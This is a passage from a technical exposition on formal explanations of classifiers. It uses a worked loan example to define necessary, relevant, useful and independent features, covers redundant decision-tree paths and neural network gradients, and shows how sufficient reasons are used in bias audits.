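"Necessary" has another meaning in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), where Watson, Gultchin and colleagues measure the necessity of a condition by the share of cases with a given outcome that satisfy it. If all 32 applicants are equally likely, having a guarantor has a necessity of 0.8 for approval, because 16 of the 20 approved applicants have one. Having both a high income and a home has a necessity of 0.4, and every approved applicant has either a guarantor or both a high income and a home. The measure describes a population, so a guarantor can have a necessity of 0.8 overall and still be necessary for Ana but not for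 Ben.

### Critical symptoms in diagnostic models

Doctors treat some symptoms as critical, meaning their presence is enough for a diagnosis. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) examined whether diagnostic models give such symptoms the same role. Their three datasets covered 569 breast tumours, 303 patients examined for heart disease, and 1,242 responses to a survey on mental health in the technology industry. They converted the features to yes/no values and compared a single-layer neural network, a logistic regression model and a model fitted by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

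No clinicians supplied the critical symptoms. Sonna and Grastien searched the training data for combinations of values that never occurred with a negative diagnosis:

- In the breast data, they chose a low mean for concave points together with a low mean for texture, which covers 180 cases.
- In the heart data, they chose female sex, typical angina and no major vessels coloured by fluoroscopy, which covers 37 cases.
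- In the survey, they found a combination of five features, but it covers only 16 cases and they did not pursue it.

Their strict criterion counts a diagnosis as aligned with clinical reasoning if it is positive and every sufficient reason contains the whole critical combination, which means that each critical feature must be necessary. All the models gave positive diagnoses in all the critical cases, but in the breast data even the best-aligned model, SGD, met the criterion in only about 14% of them. The heart models did much better. SGD failed it in under 6% of cases and the neural network in about 14%.

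A decision may fail the strict criterion only because it is overdetermined. Suppose the bank's manual lists a high income and a home as decisive. Ben's approval has {I, H} as a sufficient reason, as the manual requires, but it would fail the test because {G} is also a sufficient reason. Sonna and Grastien recognise this problem and propose a relaxed criterion, which requires only one sufficient reason to contain the critical combination, but they give no results for it.

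Their published procedure is also more lenient than the strict criterion, which requires every reason to contain all the critical features. The procedure removes all the critical features at once and checks whether the remaining features still determine the diagnosis, so a case passes if every reason contains at least one critical feature. If the program follows this procedure, the 14% is an upper bound on the share of cases that meet the strict criterion.

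The study also reports how often each feature is relevant to positive diagnoses. In the heart data, the feature most often relevant for both logistic regression and SGD was the absence of coloured vessels, in 41 and 47 of 165 cases respectively. This feature belongs to the critical combination, and Sonna and Grastien suggest that such overlap goes with better alignment. The breast data show no such overlap, but the counts there are hard to interpret. Each of the neural network's 180 critical cases must have at least one relevant feature, yet the counts for all eight features add up to only 162. The counts therefore cannot include every case in which each feature is relevant.

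The breast dataset contains 357 benign and 212 malignant tumours, and the study reports 357 positive cases, so "positive" probably means benign. If so, the alignment figures would still describe how the models behave, but the "critical symptoms" of breast cancer would be signs that a tumour is benign.

### Are irrelevant features unimportant?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, conclude that an irrelevant feature is "absolutely unimportant for the prediction". Together with the point about smaller sufficient sets in their other 2023 paper, their argument has four premises:

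1. An irrelevant feature occurs in no sufficient reason and no contrastive explanation.
2. If one holds the features of any sufficient reason fixed, the decision stays the same whatever value the irrelevant feature takes.
3. Every sufficient set that contains the irrelevant feature has a smaller sufficient subset without it.
4. Simpler explanations are better, so there is no ground for including the feature in one.

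Premise 1 follows from the definition and from duality, and premise 3 from the proof about removal given above. Premise 2 is true, but the formula that Marques-Silva and Huang give for it does not single out irrelevant features. For a feature *p*, it reads:

for every sufficient reason X, every value u of *p* and every x ∈ F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X and xₚ = u, then κ(x) = κ(v).

This only adds a condition to the definition of sufficiency, so it is true of every feature, even a necessary one such as Ana's guarantor. Her sufficient reason requires G = 1, so if u is 0, no input meets both conditions and the formula holds trivially. An irrelevant feature is different because no sufficient reason fixes its value, so it can vary whichever reason we hold fixed. Ben's income, by contrast, can vary while {G} is fixed, but not while {I, H} is.

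Premise 4 expresses a preference about explanations. Marques-Silva and Huang appeal to Occam's razor, and add that if explanations did not have to be irreducible, one could always offer the full list of features. This shows that explanations need some limit, though a bank could choose a different one, such as listing everything its staff checked. The argument does not need this preference, because removing an irrelevant feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. This is a fact about the classifier, whatever kind of explanation one prefers.

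The conclusion still requires the unstated premise that a feature can be important only by helping to guarantee the decision or to change it. Someone who measures importance by averages would deny this. The bank approves 62.5% of all applicants in the feature space and 75% of those with a high income, so a high income like Ana's counts in an applicant's favour on average. Shapley values are built from averages of this kind. The argument shows that her income doesn't help to guarantee or change the decision, but it may still matter on average.

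The main objection is that irrelevance is tied to one instance. Ana's income would matter if she had a home and no guarantor, because the bank would then approve her with a high income and refuse her with a low one. The reply is that this would be a different application with its own sufficient reasons. In her actual application she has a guarantor, so the bank approves her at any income. If she lost only the guarantor, the bank would refuse her at any income, so two other features would have to change before her income made a difference.

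The reply is sound as an account of what settled Ana's approval, but it doesn't show that a feature is absolutely irrelevant. In a book review that discusses Salmon's theory, Cosma Shalizi distinguishes variables that are absolutely irrelevant from those that are irrelevant only for certain combinations of the other variables' values. In the loan example, income is irrelevant for only 16 of the 32 applicants. Phone type and form colour are the only features that are irrelevant for all 32, and therefore absolutely irrelevant.

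The reply does not resolve the difficulty raised by Ana's home ownership, because this difficulty concerns her own application. If she acquired a home, she would still be approved, but she would then match Ben and her guarantor would no longer be necessary. Her approval depends on the guarantor partly because she has no home.

Marques-Silva and Huang's own example has the same property. Their classifier has four yes/no features and returns 1 only if the first is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, it returns 0, the first feature is irrelevant and the other three are necessary. Changing the first feature to 1 leaves the output at 0, but then no single change can alter the output, so no feature is necessary. An explanation of what guarantees a decision can therefore omit an irrelevant feature, but an explanation of how easily the decision could change may have to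 include it.

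## Unused features and how they differ from irrelevant ones

Phone type and form colour are irrelevant to all 32 decisions, yet the loan tree tests phone type on every application and form colour on none. A bank that says it did not use a feature could mean any of three things:

- The feature is absent from the model, as form colour is from the loan tree.
- The feature is present but has no effect on the function. Phone type is an example, since the subtrees for its two values are identical.
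- The model did not read the feature on this input. The tree did not read home ownership for Ana or Ben.

The table sets these senses against relevance.

| Feature | In the tree | Affects the function | Read for Ana and Ben | Ana's approval | Ben's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form colour | no | no | no | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Phone type | yes | no | yes | irrelevant | irrelevant |
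| Home owner | yes | yes | no | irrelevant | relevant |
| High income | yes | yes | yes | irrelevant | relevant |
| Guarantor | yes | yes | yes | necessary | relevant |

A feature that is absent from the model cannot affect the function, and a feature that does not affect the function is irrelevant to every decision. But whether the tree reads a feature when making a decision does not determine whether the feature is relevant to that decision. The tree reads Ana's income, which is irrelevant to her approval, and does not read Ben's home ownership, which is relevant to his. A log of the tree's tests is therefore not enough to identify the relevant features.

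The log does support a weaker conclusion. A feature the tree did not read is not necessary, because changing it alone leaves the run on the same path. The features on the path are also sufficient by themselves, so they contain a sufficient reason without the unread feature. An unread feature can therefore be relevant only if the decision has more than one sufficient reason. Ana's approval has only one, so every feature the tree did not read in her case is irrelevant.

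The tree skips home ownership for 24 of the 32 applicants. Home ownership is irrelevant for 16 of them, but for the other eight it is part of a sufficient reason for the decision. These eight are Ben, the three applicants who differ from him only in phone type, form colour or both, and four applicants with a low income, no guarantor and no home, for whom {G, H} is one of two sufficient reasons for the refusal. The bank could truthfully tell all 24, including these eight, that it never looked at whether they owned a home.

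Which features go untested also depends on how the bank implements the rule. Suppose it builds a new tree that tests home ownership first, then income for home owners, and tests for a guarantor only if those answers have not led to approval. The new tree computes the same function, so the sufficient reasons are the same. But it approves Ben on his home and income and never tests for his guarantor.

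A feature can be unused but relevant even in a tree with no superfluous tests. The classifier (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) has such a tree, which tests Z first, then X if Z = 1 or Y if Z = 0. When all three features equal 1, the tree tests Z and X but not Y, although Y is relevant because it belongs to the sufficient reason {X, Y}.

### Useful features

Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if there is at least one input on which changing that feature alone changes the decision. In symbols, feature *i* is useful if

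for some x ∈ F and some u ∈ D*ᵢ*: κ(x) ≠ κ(x′), where x′ is x with the value of *i* changed to u.

Usefulness is a property of the whole function, so it does not vary between applicants. Income, guarantor and home ownership are useful, while phone type and form colour are not. Capdevielle and Cifuentes also build an importance score from the number of inputs on which a feature is decisive in this way.

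They give an example of a formula that mentions a variable to no effect:

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₅) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₄ ∨ ¬x₅) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₅).

The variable x₁ occurs in the first and last brackets. If x₁ is 1, the first bracket is true and the last reduces to ¬x₂ ∨ x₅. If x₁ is 0, the last bracket is true and the first reduces to ¬x₂ ∨ x₅. Together, the two brackets impose the same condition in both cases, so x₁ is not useful, while the other four variables are.

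The same formula shows how usefulness differs from relevance. On the input where x₃ and x₄ are 1 and the rest are 0, the formula is true. The sufficient reasons for this decision are {x₂, x₃} and {x₂, x₄}, so x₁ and x₅ are both irrelevant to it. But x₅ determines the outcome whenever x₂ and x₄ are both 1, whereas x₁ never affects it.

Logicians had drawn the same distinction for formulas much earlier. Lang, Liberatore and Marquis (2011), in *Propositional Independence*, a paper that first appeared in 2003, call a formula syntactically independent of a variable if the variable does not occur in it. They call it independent of the variable, without qualification, if some equivalent formula omits the variable. Checking the syntactic version only takes a look at the formula, but they raise two objections to it. Two equivalent formulas may mention different variables, and a formula may mention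 a variable about which it carries no information. They prove that independence in the stronger sense is equivalent to each of the following:

- Flipping the variable never changes whether the formula is true.
- Fixing the variable at 0 and fixing it at 1 give equivalent formulas.
- No prime implicant of the formula contains the variable.

A yes/no feature meets the flipping condition exactly when it is not useful. Lang and colleagues note that this idea had already appeared under several names, including "influenceability" and "redundancy".

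*On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) uses the same definition and illustrates it with (X ∧ Y) ∨ (¬X ∧ Y), which is equivalent to Y. The loan tree can be written as a formula of the same form, (P ∧ f) ∨ (¬P ∧ f), which is equivalent to f.

A feature without effect can always be removed from the model. Lang and colleagues describe a procedure that substitutes a constant for each variable the formula doesn't depend on. The resulting formula is equivalent and mentions only the variables it depends on. In the loan tree, fixing P at 1 leaves only the smartphone subtree, with five paths instead of ten. Phone type is then absent from the model, like form colour. The new tree still doesn't read home ownership for Ana or Ben.

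Lang and colleagues also define a finer notion that accounts for direction. Owning a home can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse, so in their terms the loan rule depends on the literal H but is independent of the literal ¬H. The bank can therefore truthfully say that owning a home never counts against an applicant, even though home ownership is a useful feature.

### Relevant to one decision, necessary to another

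Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that the following statements about a feature *t* are equivalent:

1. *t* is useful.
2. *t* is necessary to some decision.
3. *t* is relevant to some decision.

Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent because a feature is useful exactly when it passes the one-feature test for necessity on at least one input. Statement 2 implies 3 because every necessary feature is relevant.

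To show that 3 implies 1, suppose *t* is relevant to the decision on an input v, so that it belongs to some sufficient reason S.

- S is minimal, so it is no longer sufficient without *t*. Some input w therefore agrees with v on the rest of S but receives a different decision.
- The inputs v and w must differ on *t*. Otherwise they would agree on all of S and receive the same decision.
- Now change the value of *t* in w to its value in v. The resulting input agrees with v on all of S, so it receives the same decision as v.
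- Changing *t* alone has thus changed the decision on w, so *t* is useful.

For example, Ben's home ownership belongs to his sufficient reason {I, H}. {I} alone is not sufficient, because the bank refuses an applicant who has a high income but neither a home nor a guarantor. If that applicant acquires a home, the bank approves. Owning a home is relevant but not necessary to Ben's approval, while lacking one is necessary to the other applicant's refusal.

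For yes/no features, the prime-implicant condition of Lang and colleagues already contains part of this result. A variable that occurs in no prime implicant of the approval rule is not relevant to any approval. Lang and colleagues also prove that a formula and its negation depend on the same variables, so the same holds for refusals. The newer theorem extends to features with many values and classifiers with more than two classes, and it adds the connection with necessity.

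Overdetermination can therefore hide a feature's role in one decision but not in all decisions. For example, under the rule that requires at least ten of 20 features, if an applicant has exactly ten, each of them is necessary. Changing one feature at a time on Ben's application reveals nothing, but running the same test on all 32 applications would find every useful feature.

Phone type and form colour are not useful, so by the theorem they are not relevant to any decision, and there is no need to list sufficient reasons to show this. The time it takes to show that a feature is not useful depends heavily on the type of model. The proof assumes that w is a possible input, although nobody may ever submit such an application.

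### The smallest set that settles every application

The loan classifier's three useful features are the same three that make up its smallest globally sufficient set. The two sets coincide for every classifier. The useful features are globally sufficient, and every globally sufficient set contains them:

- Take two inputs that agree on all the useful features. One can turn the first into the second by changing the remaining features one at a time. None of these is useful, so no step changes the decision, and both inputs receive the same one.
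- Now take a set that leaves out a useful feature. Some two inputs differ only in that feature and receive different decisions. They agree on every feature in the set, so the set is not globally sufficient.

Bassan and colleagues, who call a globally sufficient set a "global sufficient reason", prove uniqueness differently. They show that if S and T are globally sufficient, so is the set of features they share. Suppose the inputs x and z agree on the shared features, and let a third input, w, have x's values on S and z's values on all other features. Since w agrees with x on S, it receives the same decision as x. It also agrees with z on T, because x and z have the same values wherever S and T overlap, so it receives the same decision as z. The decisions for x and z are therefore the same.

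The argument fails for a single decision. {G} and {I, H} are both sufficient for Ben, but their intersection is the empty set, which is not sufficient. The last step fails because {I, H} determines the decision for Ben's values but not for everyone's. The order of the features therefore affects which reason the deletion algorithm finds for Ben. In the global version, every order leads to the same set, as Bassan and colleagues point out.

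They also prove that each feature in this set is necessary for some input, and that every other feature is "globally redundant", meaning that it can be dropped from any sufficient set for any input. Their written proof goes directly from "necessary for no input" to "redundant for every input". That inference would fail for a single decision such as Ben's, where no feature is necessary but three are relevant. It holds across all inputs because a feature relevant to one decision must be necessary to some decision, but the proof omits the argument for this.

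*Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, by Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, uses "global sufficient reason" in another sense, to mean a condition that guarantees a particular class for every input that satisfies it. A condition is a list of equalities and inequalities, between features or between a feature and a value, that must all hold. In the paper's example, a bank approves anyone who has stable employment and whose debt status equals their credit history. Such applicants have either both debt and a good credit record or neither.

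The two definitions give different results for the loan classifier. Under Calautti and colleagues' definition, "Guarantor = yes" is a global sufficient reason for approval, because the bank approves everyone with a guarantor. Under Bassan and colleagues' definition, the set {G} is not a global sufficient reason, because applicants without a guarantor may be approved or refused. The set {I, G, H} does satisfy Bassan and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't specify feature values, so it cannot guarantee approval or refusal.

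The definition based on conditions does not give a unique answer either. Calautti and colleagues look for maximal conditions. On one definition, a condition is maximal if it guarantees the class and no weaker condition does. For approval by the loan classifier, the maximal conditions include "guarantor = yes", "high income = yes and home owner = yes", and "home owner = yes and high income ≠ guarantor". The last describes home owners who have either a high income or a guarantor, but not both. Applicants can learn from a maximal condition what would be enough to get a loan, but not which features the bank uses, since "guarantor = yes" omits two useful ones.

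### Surplus tests on decision-tree paths

The loan tree still has surplus tests after the test on phone type is removed, because a path can test a useful feature that its decision does not require. Izza and colleagues call a path explanation-redundant if its features do not form a minimal set that guarantees the class for every input on the path. All ten paths in the loan tree are redundant because each tests phone type. Without that test, five paths remain, and four are still redundant. The exception is the path that refuses applicants with a low income and no guarantor.

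The bank could do better by testing for a guarantor first, then income, then home ownership. That tree has only four paths:

| Path | Decision | Surplus test |
|---|---|---|
| G = 1 | approve | none |
| G = 0, I = 0 | refuse | none |
| G = 0, I = 1, H = 1 | approve | G |
| G = 0, I = 1, H = 0 | refuse | I |

Every tree for the loan rule has at least one surplus test. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree has none only if every path is a prime implicant for the class at its end. The approving paths would then have to be G and I ∧ H, with both needed to cover all 20 approvals. Ben satisfies both, but each instance fits exactly one path in a decision tree.

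All but one of the features tested on a path can be irrelevant, however many features there are. Izza and colleagues consider a function that returns 1 if at least one of *m* yes/no features is 1. Whichever feature a tree tests first, the value 1 ends the run and the value 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. Some path must therefore test all *m* features, with only the last equal to 1. With 20 features, the input on that path goes through 20 tests, but the last feature alone guarantees the result, so the other 19 are irrelevant. Yet all 20 features are useful, and removing any node from the tree would change the function.

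Surplus tests are also common in published trees and trees built from data. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives an example from PlayTennis, a textbook dataset about whether the weather suits a game. Software from the company Interpretable AI produced a tree that tests both humidity and outlook for a humid, overcast day, although overcast weather alone is enough for the prediction. In the paper's experiments, most paths were redundant for a significant number of the publicly available datasets tested. For some trees, the redundant paths covered as much as 98% of the feature space.

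The 2022 paper by Izza and colleagues adds evidence from several kinds of tree:

- Most of the example trees that they took from textbooks and surveys contain redundant paths.
- In published trees from algorithms designed to find optimal, and often sparse, trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths are redundant.
- In one of these trees, a path tests five features although two are enough, so 60% of its features are surplus.
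- In some trees learned from more complex datasets, a path has over seven times as many surplus features as its explanation has features.

These figures support the claim that a path is a poor explanation when one wants a short one, but they do not measure how many people receive a poor explanation. A share of the feature space counts every combination of values equally, even those that hardly anyone has, and a share of paths ignores how many inputs follow each path.

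A surplus feature can still be relevant. Izza and colleagues define surplus relative to one chosen explanation, and they consider only explanations that lie within the path. Ben's path in the original loan tree tests phone type, income and guarantor, and the only explanation within it is {G}, so phone type and income are both surplus. Phone type is irrelevant, but income is relevant through {I, H}, which falls outside the path because the tree did not test Ben's home ownership. An irrelevant feature on a path is always surplus, so the percentages are an upper limit on the share of tested features that were irrelevant.

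Izza and colleagues deliberately leave out reasons like {I, H}. They argue that such a reason offers little insight into the prediction for the inputs that follow the path, some of which do not share the values it cites. Ana, for example, follows the same path as Ben but has no home. The restriction suits an account of what the tree did, which was the same for both, but not a question about Ben's own case, because path explanations cannot distinguish his approval from Ana's.

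### Weights and gradients in neural networks

A typical neural network reads every feature each time it classifies an input. To find out whether it uses a feature, people may look at its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. If all the weights on a feature are zero where it enters the network, the feature cannot influence the decision. But a nonzero weight does not prove that the feature has any influence.

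The loan rule can run on a perceptron, the simplest neural network, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. It approves if

2G + I + H ≥ 2.

A guarantor alone reaches the threshold, and so do a high income and a home together. If form colour is added with a weight of one half, the perceptron approves when 2G + I + H + ½C ≥ 2. The other three terms always add up to a whole number. If that number is 2 or more, the perceptron approves regardless of form colour, and if it is 1 or less, adding one half still leaves the total below 2. Form colour therefore never changes the decision, even though its weight is nonzero.

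Raising the threshold slightly, to 2.25, would make form colour matter, because an applicant with a guarantor but neither a high income nor a home would then get the loan only on a blue form. Bassan and colleagues use a perceptron of this kind in a proof. One of its weights is one half, the others are positive whole numbers, and its threshold is a quarter above a whole number T. The feature with weight one half affects the output only if some of the other weights add up to exactly T. So whether a feature matters can depend on the rest of the network as well as on its own weight. In networks with more layers, a feature's contributions along two routes can also cancel out.

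The gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. A feature can have a gradient of zero and still affect the output. In the networks that Calautti and colleagues study, the last unit outputs 1 if its total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. This output is constant on either side of the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even for features that decide many cases.

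Taking the gradient of the score before the threshold does not solve the problem. The hidden units in these networks output max(0, x), which is constant at 0 for every negative x. With one such unit, a network can implement the loan rule by approving if

G + max(0, I + H − 1) ≥ 1.

For an applicant with no guarantor, a low income and no home, the hidden unit receives −1 and outputs 0. A slight increase in H leaves the unit's output at 0, so the gradient for home ownership is zero. Yet home ownership is useful, and it is relevant to this refusal through the sufficient reason {G, H}. The gradient doesn't show this because it describes the effect of tiny changes to one feature, whereas relevance can depend on full changes to several features at once.

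## Decisions that do not depend on a group of features

The bank would still approve Ben if he had no guarantor, and it would still approve him if he had a low income, but it would refuse him if both were true. Telling Ben "your guarantor made no difference, and neither did your income" would be right about each feature separately but wrong about the two together. Statements about several features therefore need their own definition.

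Darwiche and Marquis call a decision independent of a set of features if it stays the same however those features change, separately or together, while all the others keep their values. In symbols, the decision on an instance v is independent of a set X if

for every x ∈ F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

They also call the features in X "irrelevant" to the decision, which conflicts with the definition based on sufficient reasons. In their sense, G is irrelevant to Ben's approval, because the bank would approve him without a guarantor. Yet {G} is one of his two sufficient reasons, so G is relevant in the sense of Huang and colleagues. For a single feature, "irrelevant" in Darwiche and Marquis's sense means only "not necessary", so each of Ben's five features is irrelevant. Saying that the decision is independent of the features, instead of calling the features irrelevant, avoids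 the conflict.

### Independence and sufficient reasons

A decision is independent of X exactly when at least one of its sufficient reasons contains no feature from X. This restates a step in the proof of the hitting-set duality. The decision stays the same however the features in X change exactly when the features outside X are sufficient, that is, when they contain a sufficient reason.

Ben's sufficient reasons, {G} and {I, H}, give these results:

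| Features free to change | Sufficient reason that avoids them | Ben's approval |
|---|---|---|
| {G} | {I, H} | independent |
| {I, H} | {G} | independent |
| {G, I} | none | not independent |
| {G, H} | none | not independent |
| {G, P, C} | {I, H} | independent |

A decision that is independent of a set of features is also independent of every subset of it. If Ben's approval stays the same under every change to I and H, it stays the same under every change to I alone. But a decision can be independent of two sets and still depend on their union. Ben's approval is independent of {G} and of {I, H}, and therefore of {I}, but not of {G, I}. The smallest sets on which a decision depends are its contrastive explanations, which for Ben are {G, I} and {G, H}. Each of the largest sets it is independent of contains exactly the features outside one sufficient reason. For Ben, these sets are {I, H,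 P, C} and {G, P, C}.

Whether two features can change together without changing the decision also depends on the values of the other features. Darwiche and Marquis illustrate this with the formula (X ∨ Y) ∧ Z. When all three variables are true, flipping X or Y alone leaves the formula true, but flipping both makes it false. When Z is false, the formula is false regardless of X and Y.

Let N be the set of all features that are irrelevant to a decision in the sense that they occur in no sufficient reason for it. If the decision is independent of some set X, it is also independent of X and N combined, because some sufficient reason contains no feature in X, and no sufficient reason contains a feature in N. When X is empty, this shows that all the irrelevant features can change at once without affecting the decision. For example, Ana's income, home, phone type and form colour can all change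 together and she will still be approved.

Relevant features lack this property. If *t* belongs to a sufficient reason S, the decision is independent of the features outside S. Adding *t* to those features leaves only the rest of S fixed, which is not sufficient because S is minimal. The irrelevant features are therefore exactly those that one can add to any independent set without losing independence. Adding Ben's guarantor to {I, H}, for example, loses independence.

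### Features and characteristics

Darwiche and Marquis use a loan classifier of their own. It has four yes/no features: whether the applicant defaulted on an earlier loan (D), has a guarantor (G), owns a home (H) and has a high income (I). The lender approves if

(H ∨ I) ∧ (¬D ∨ G) ∧ (¬D ∨ I).

Every applicant needs a home or a high income, and anyone who has defaulted needs both a guarantor and a high income.

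Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has defaulted, owns a home and has a guarantor, but does not have a high income. Whether owning a home counted against this applicant is a question about a characteristic, "owns a home = yes", and not about the feature as a whole. A decision is independent of a set of characteristics if changing any or all of the ones the applicant has would leave the decision the same. Characteristics in the set that the applicant lacks do not affect whether this condition holds.

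By this definition, the refusal is independent of the characteristics "has not defaulted" and "owns a home". The applicant lacks the first, and the lender would still refuse them if they did not own a home. But the refusal is not independent of the features D and H. If the applicant had not defaulted, owning a home would have been enough for approval.

Darwiche and Marquis prove that independence of a set of features implies independence of any corresponding characteristics, and the example shows that the converse fails. Independence of characteristics, the weaker notion, suits questions such as which applicants the lender refused, but not because of an earlier default. Some of those applicants have never defaulted, and the lender would have refused the others even with a clean record.

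### Selecting every independent decision

Testing one decision for independence is a matter of checking whether the remaining features are sufficient. An auditor may instead want a description of all the applicants whose approval is independent of certain features. Darwiche and Marquis obtain it by universal quantification, which for a yes/no feature X and a formula φ is

∀X·φ = (φ with X = 1) ∧ (φ with X = 0).

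An applicant satisfies the new formula exactly when φ is true for both values of X. To cover several features, one repeats the step for each, in any order. George Boole used the operation in 1854 and called it "elimination". Darwiche and Marquis interpret it as selection. Applied to an approval rule, it selects the applicants whose approval does not depend on the quantified features.

The calculation is short when the formula is in conjunctive normal form (CNF), meaning that it consists of brackets joined by "and", each containing conditions joined by "or". One simply deletes every condition on the quantified features. With D and H deleted, the lender's rule

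(H ∨ I) ∧ (¬D ∨ G) ∧ (¬D ∨ I)

becomes I ∧ G ∧ I, or simply G ∧ I. The lender approves applicants with a guarantor and a high income whether or not they own a home or have defaulted, and it approves nobody else on those terms.

Deletion works because the lender approves only when every bracket contains at least one true condition. If a bracket is true only because of its conditions on D and H, some change to D and H makes all of those false, and the lender refuses. If every bracket contains some other true condition, no change to D and H can alter the decision. The argument assumes that no bracket contains both a condition and its negation. Such a bracket is always true, so one can drop it beforehand.

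Sometimes deletion empties a bracket. An empty "or" is false, so the whole formula becomes false. This happens when one deletes D and G from the lender's rule, because the second bracket contains nothing else. No approval is therefore independent of both default and guarantor. For refusals, one starts from the negation of the rule, also in CNF:

(D ∨ ¬I) ∧ (D ∨ ¬H) ∧ (¬G ∨ ¬I).

Deleting D and G here leaves ¬I ∧ ¬H. The lender refuses anyone with neither a high income nor a home, whatever their record and whether or not they have a guarantor. So a set of features can matter to every approval but not to every refusal.

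For characteristics, one deletes only the named conditions. Deleting D and H from the refusal formula while keeping ¬D and ¬H leaves ¬I ∧ ¬H, which describes four applicants. The lender refused none of them for having defaulted or for owning a home. Deleting all conditions on both features empties the second bracket, so no refusal is independent of the features D and H.

We get the complete reason for a decision the same way, by deleting from the rule every characteristic that the applicant lacks. In CNF, the bank's rule for Ana and Ben is (G ∨ I) ∧ (G ∨ H). Ana has no home, so we delete H from the second bracket and the formula reduces to G, her complete reason. Ben has all three characteristics, so we delete nothing and his complete reason is the whole formula.

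Deletion takes time proportional to the length of the formula, but rewriting a model in CNF can make it exponentially longer. Another method is to list all the prime implicants and keep those that do not mention the quantified features. The list must be complete, because a cover can omit some prime implicants. For example, both terms of the cover (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) mention Z, but quantifying Z gives X ∧ Y, a prime implicant that this cover omits.

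### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Protected features are features that a decision should not depend on, such as gender or ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if some change to the protected features alone would alter it, which means the decision depends on the set of protected features. They call a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. A biased decision can be favourable or unfavourable to the applicant.

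Their first theorem states that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature. This follows from the result about independence. A decision is unbiased when it is independent of the protected features, which is true exactly when some sufficient reason contains none of them.

The sufficient reasons for a biased decision need not all contain the same protected feature. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected. Bob is a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam. His sufficient reasons are {grades, gender} and {grades, hometown}. Each contains a protected feature, so his admission is biased. Yet he would still be admitted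 if only his gender or only his hometown were different, so an auditor who tests protected features one at a time will miss cases like his.

The second theorem states that a classifier is biased exactly when some sufficient reason for some decision contains a protected feature. If a classifier is biased, it makes a biased decision. That decision has at least one sufficient reason, which contains a protected feature by the first theorem. Conversely, if a protected feature occurs in some sufficient reason, it is relevant to a decision. By Capdevielle and Cifuentes' theorem, it is then necessary to some decision, perhaps a different one. Changing the feature alone can alter that decision, so the decision and the classifier are biased.

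A classifier is biased exactly when at least one protected feature is useful. Testing protected features one at a time is therefore enough to assess a classifier for bias, provided the test covers every input.

Suppose a regulator decides that guarantors give an unfair advantage to people with wealthy relatives, and makes G a protected feature. Ben's approval is unbiased because one of his sufficient reasons, {I, H}, does not contain G. His other sufficient reason, {G}, proves that the classifier is biased, and Ana's approval is one of the biased decisions. Quantifying G in (G ∨ I) ∧ (G ∨ H) leaves I ∧ H, which is true of eight of the 20 approved applicants. The other 12 approvals are biased, and so are all 12 refusals, because the bank would approve any of those applicants if they had a guarantor.

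A single sufficient reason supports different conclusions depending on which features it contains. If the bank shows Ben {I, H}, he can conclude that his approval was unbiased, but he learns nothing about bias in the classifier. If it shows him {G}, he can conclude that the classifier is biased, but not that his own approval was biased.

Universal quantification also gives a formula for all the biased approvals, f ∧ ¬(∀X₁, …, Xₙ·f), where f is the approval rule and X₁ to Xₙ are the protected features. Darwiche and Marquis apply it to another college classifier with five features, where having a rich hometown is the protected feature. Six of the 32 possible applicants are admitted but would be rejected if their hometown were not rich. To check whether any of them failed the entrance exam, one adds that condition to the formula, which then simplifies to "failed the exam, good grades, work experience,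 rich hometown". Two of the six fit this description, a first-time applicant and one who has applied before.

*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) compares two standards for a fair classifier. Existential fairness requires every decision to have at least one sufficient reason without protected features, and universal fairness requires all the sufficient reasons for every decision to be free of them. Ben's decision, taken alone, meets only the first standard, since one of his reasons contains G and the other does not. If every combination of feature values can occur, however, a classifier that meets one standard also meets the other. This is because a protected feature in any reason for any decision implies that some decision, possibly a different one, is biased, and all the reasons for a biased decision contain a protected feature.

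Both standards also coincide with "fairness through unawareness", which requires that two people who differ only in protected features receive the same decision. Despite its name, this condition concerns only the function a model computes, so a model can read gender on every run and still meet it, just as the loan tree reads phone type without any effect on the outcome.

### Audits from 2026

In *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) apply the definition of a biased decision to a neural network that predicts from 19 yes/no features whether people in the technology industry will seek treatment for their mental health. The network is right 74% of the time. The protected feature is gender, coded as male or not male. For each of 1,257 survey respondents, they check whether any sufficient reason for the prediction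 omits gender.

Such a reason existed for 864 respondents, or about 69%. The other 393 predictions were biased, and 290 of those were that the person would not seek treatment. The paper's percentages imply about 611 such predictions in total, so gender was necessary to nearly half of them, compared with about a sixth of the predictions that someone would seek treatment. Sonna and colleagues ran the same check on every feature and found that only a family history of mental illness was necessary more often than gender, in 627 predictions.

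When gender is the only protected feature and is coded as yes/no, flipping it and running the network once more gives this audit the same answer as a program that searches for sufficient reasons. The search becomes useful when there are several protected features, because the number of combinations to try grows exponentially.

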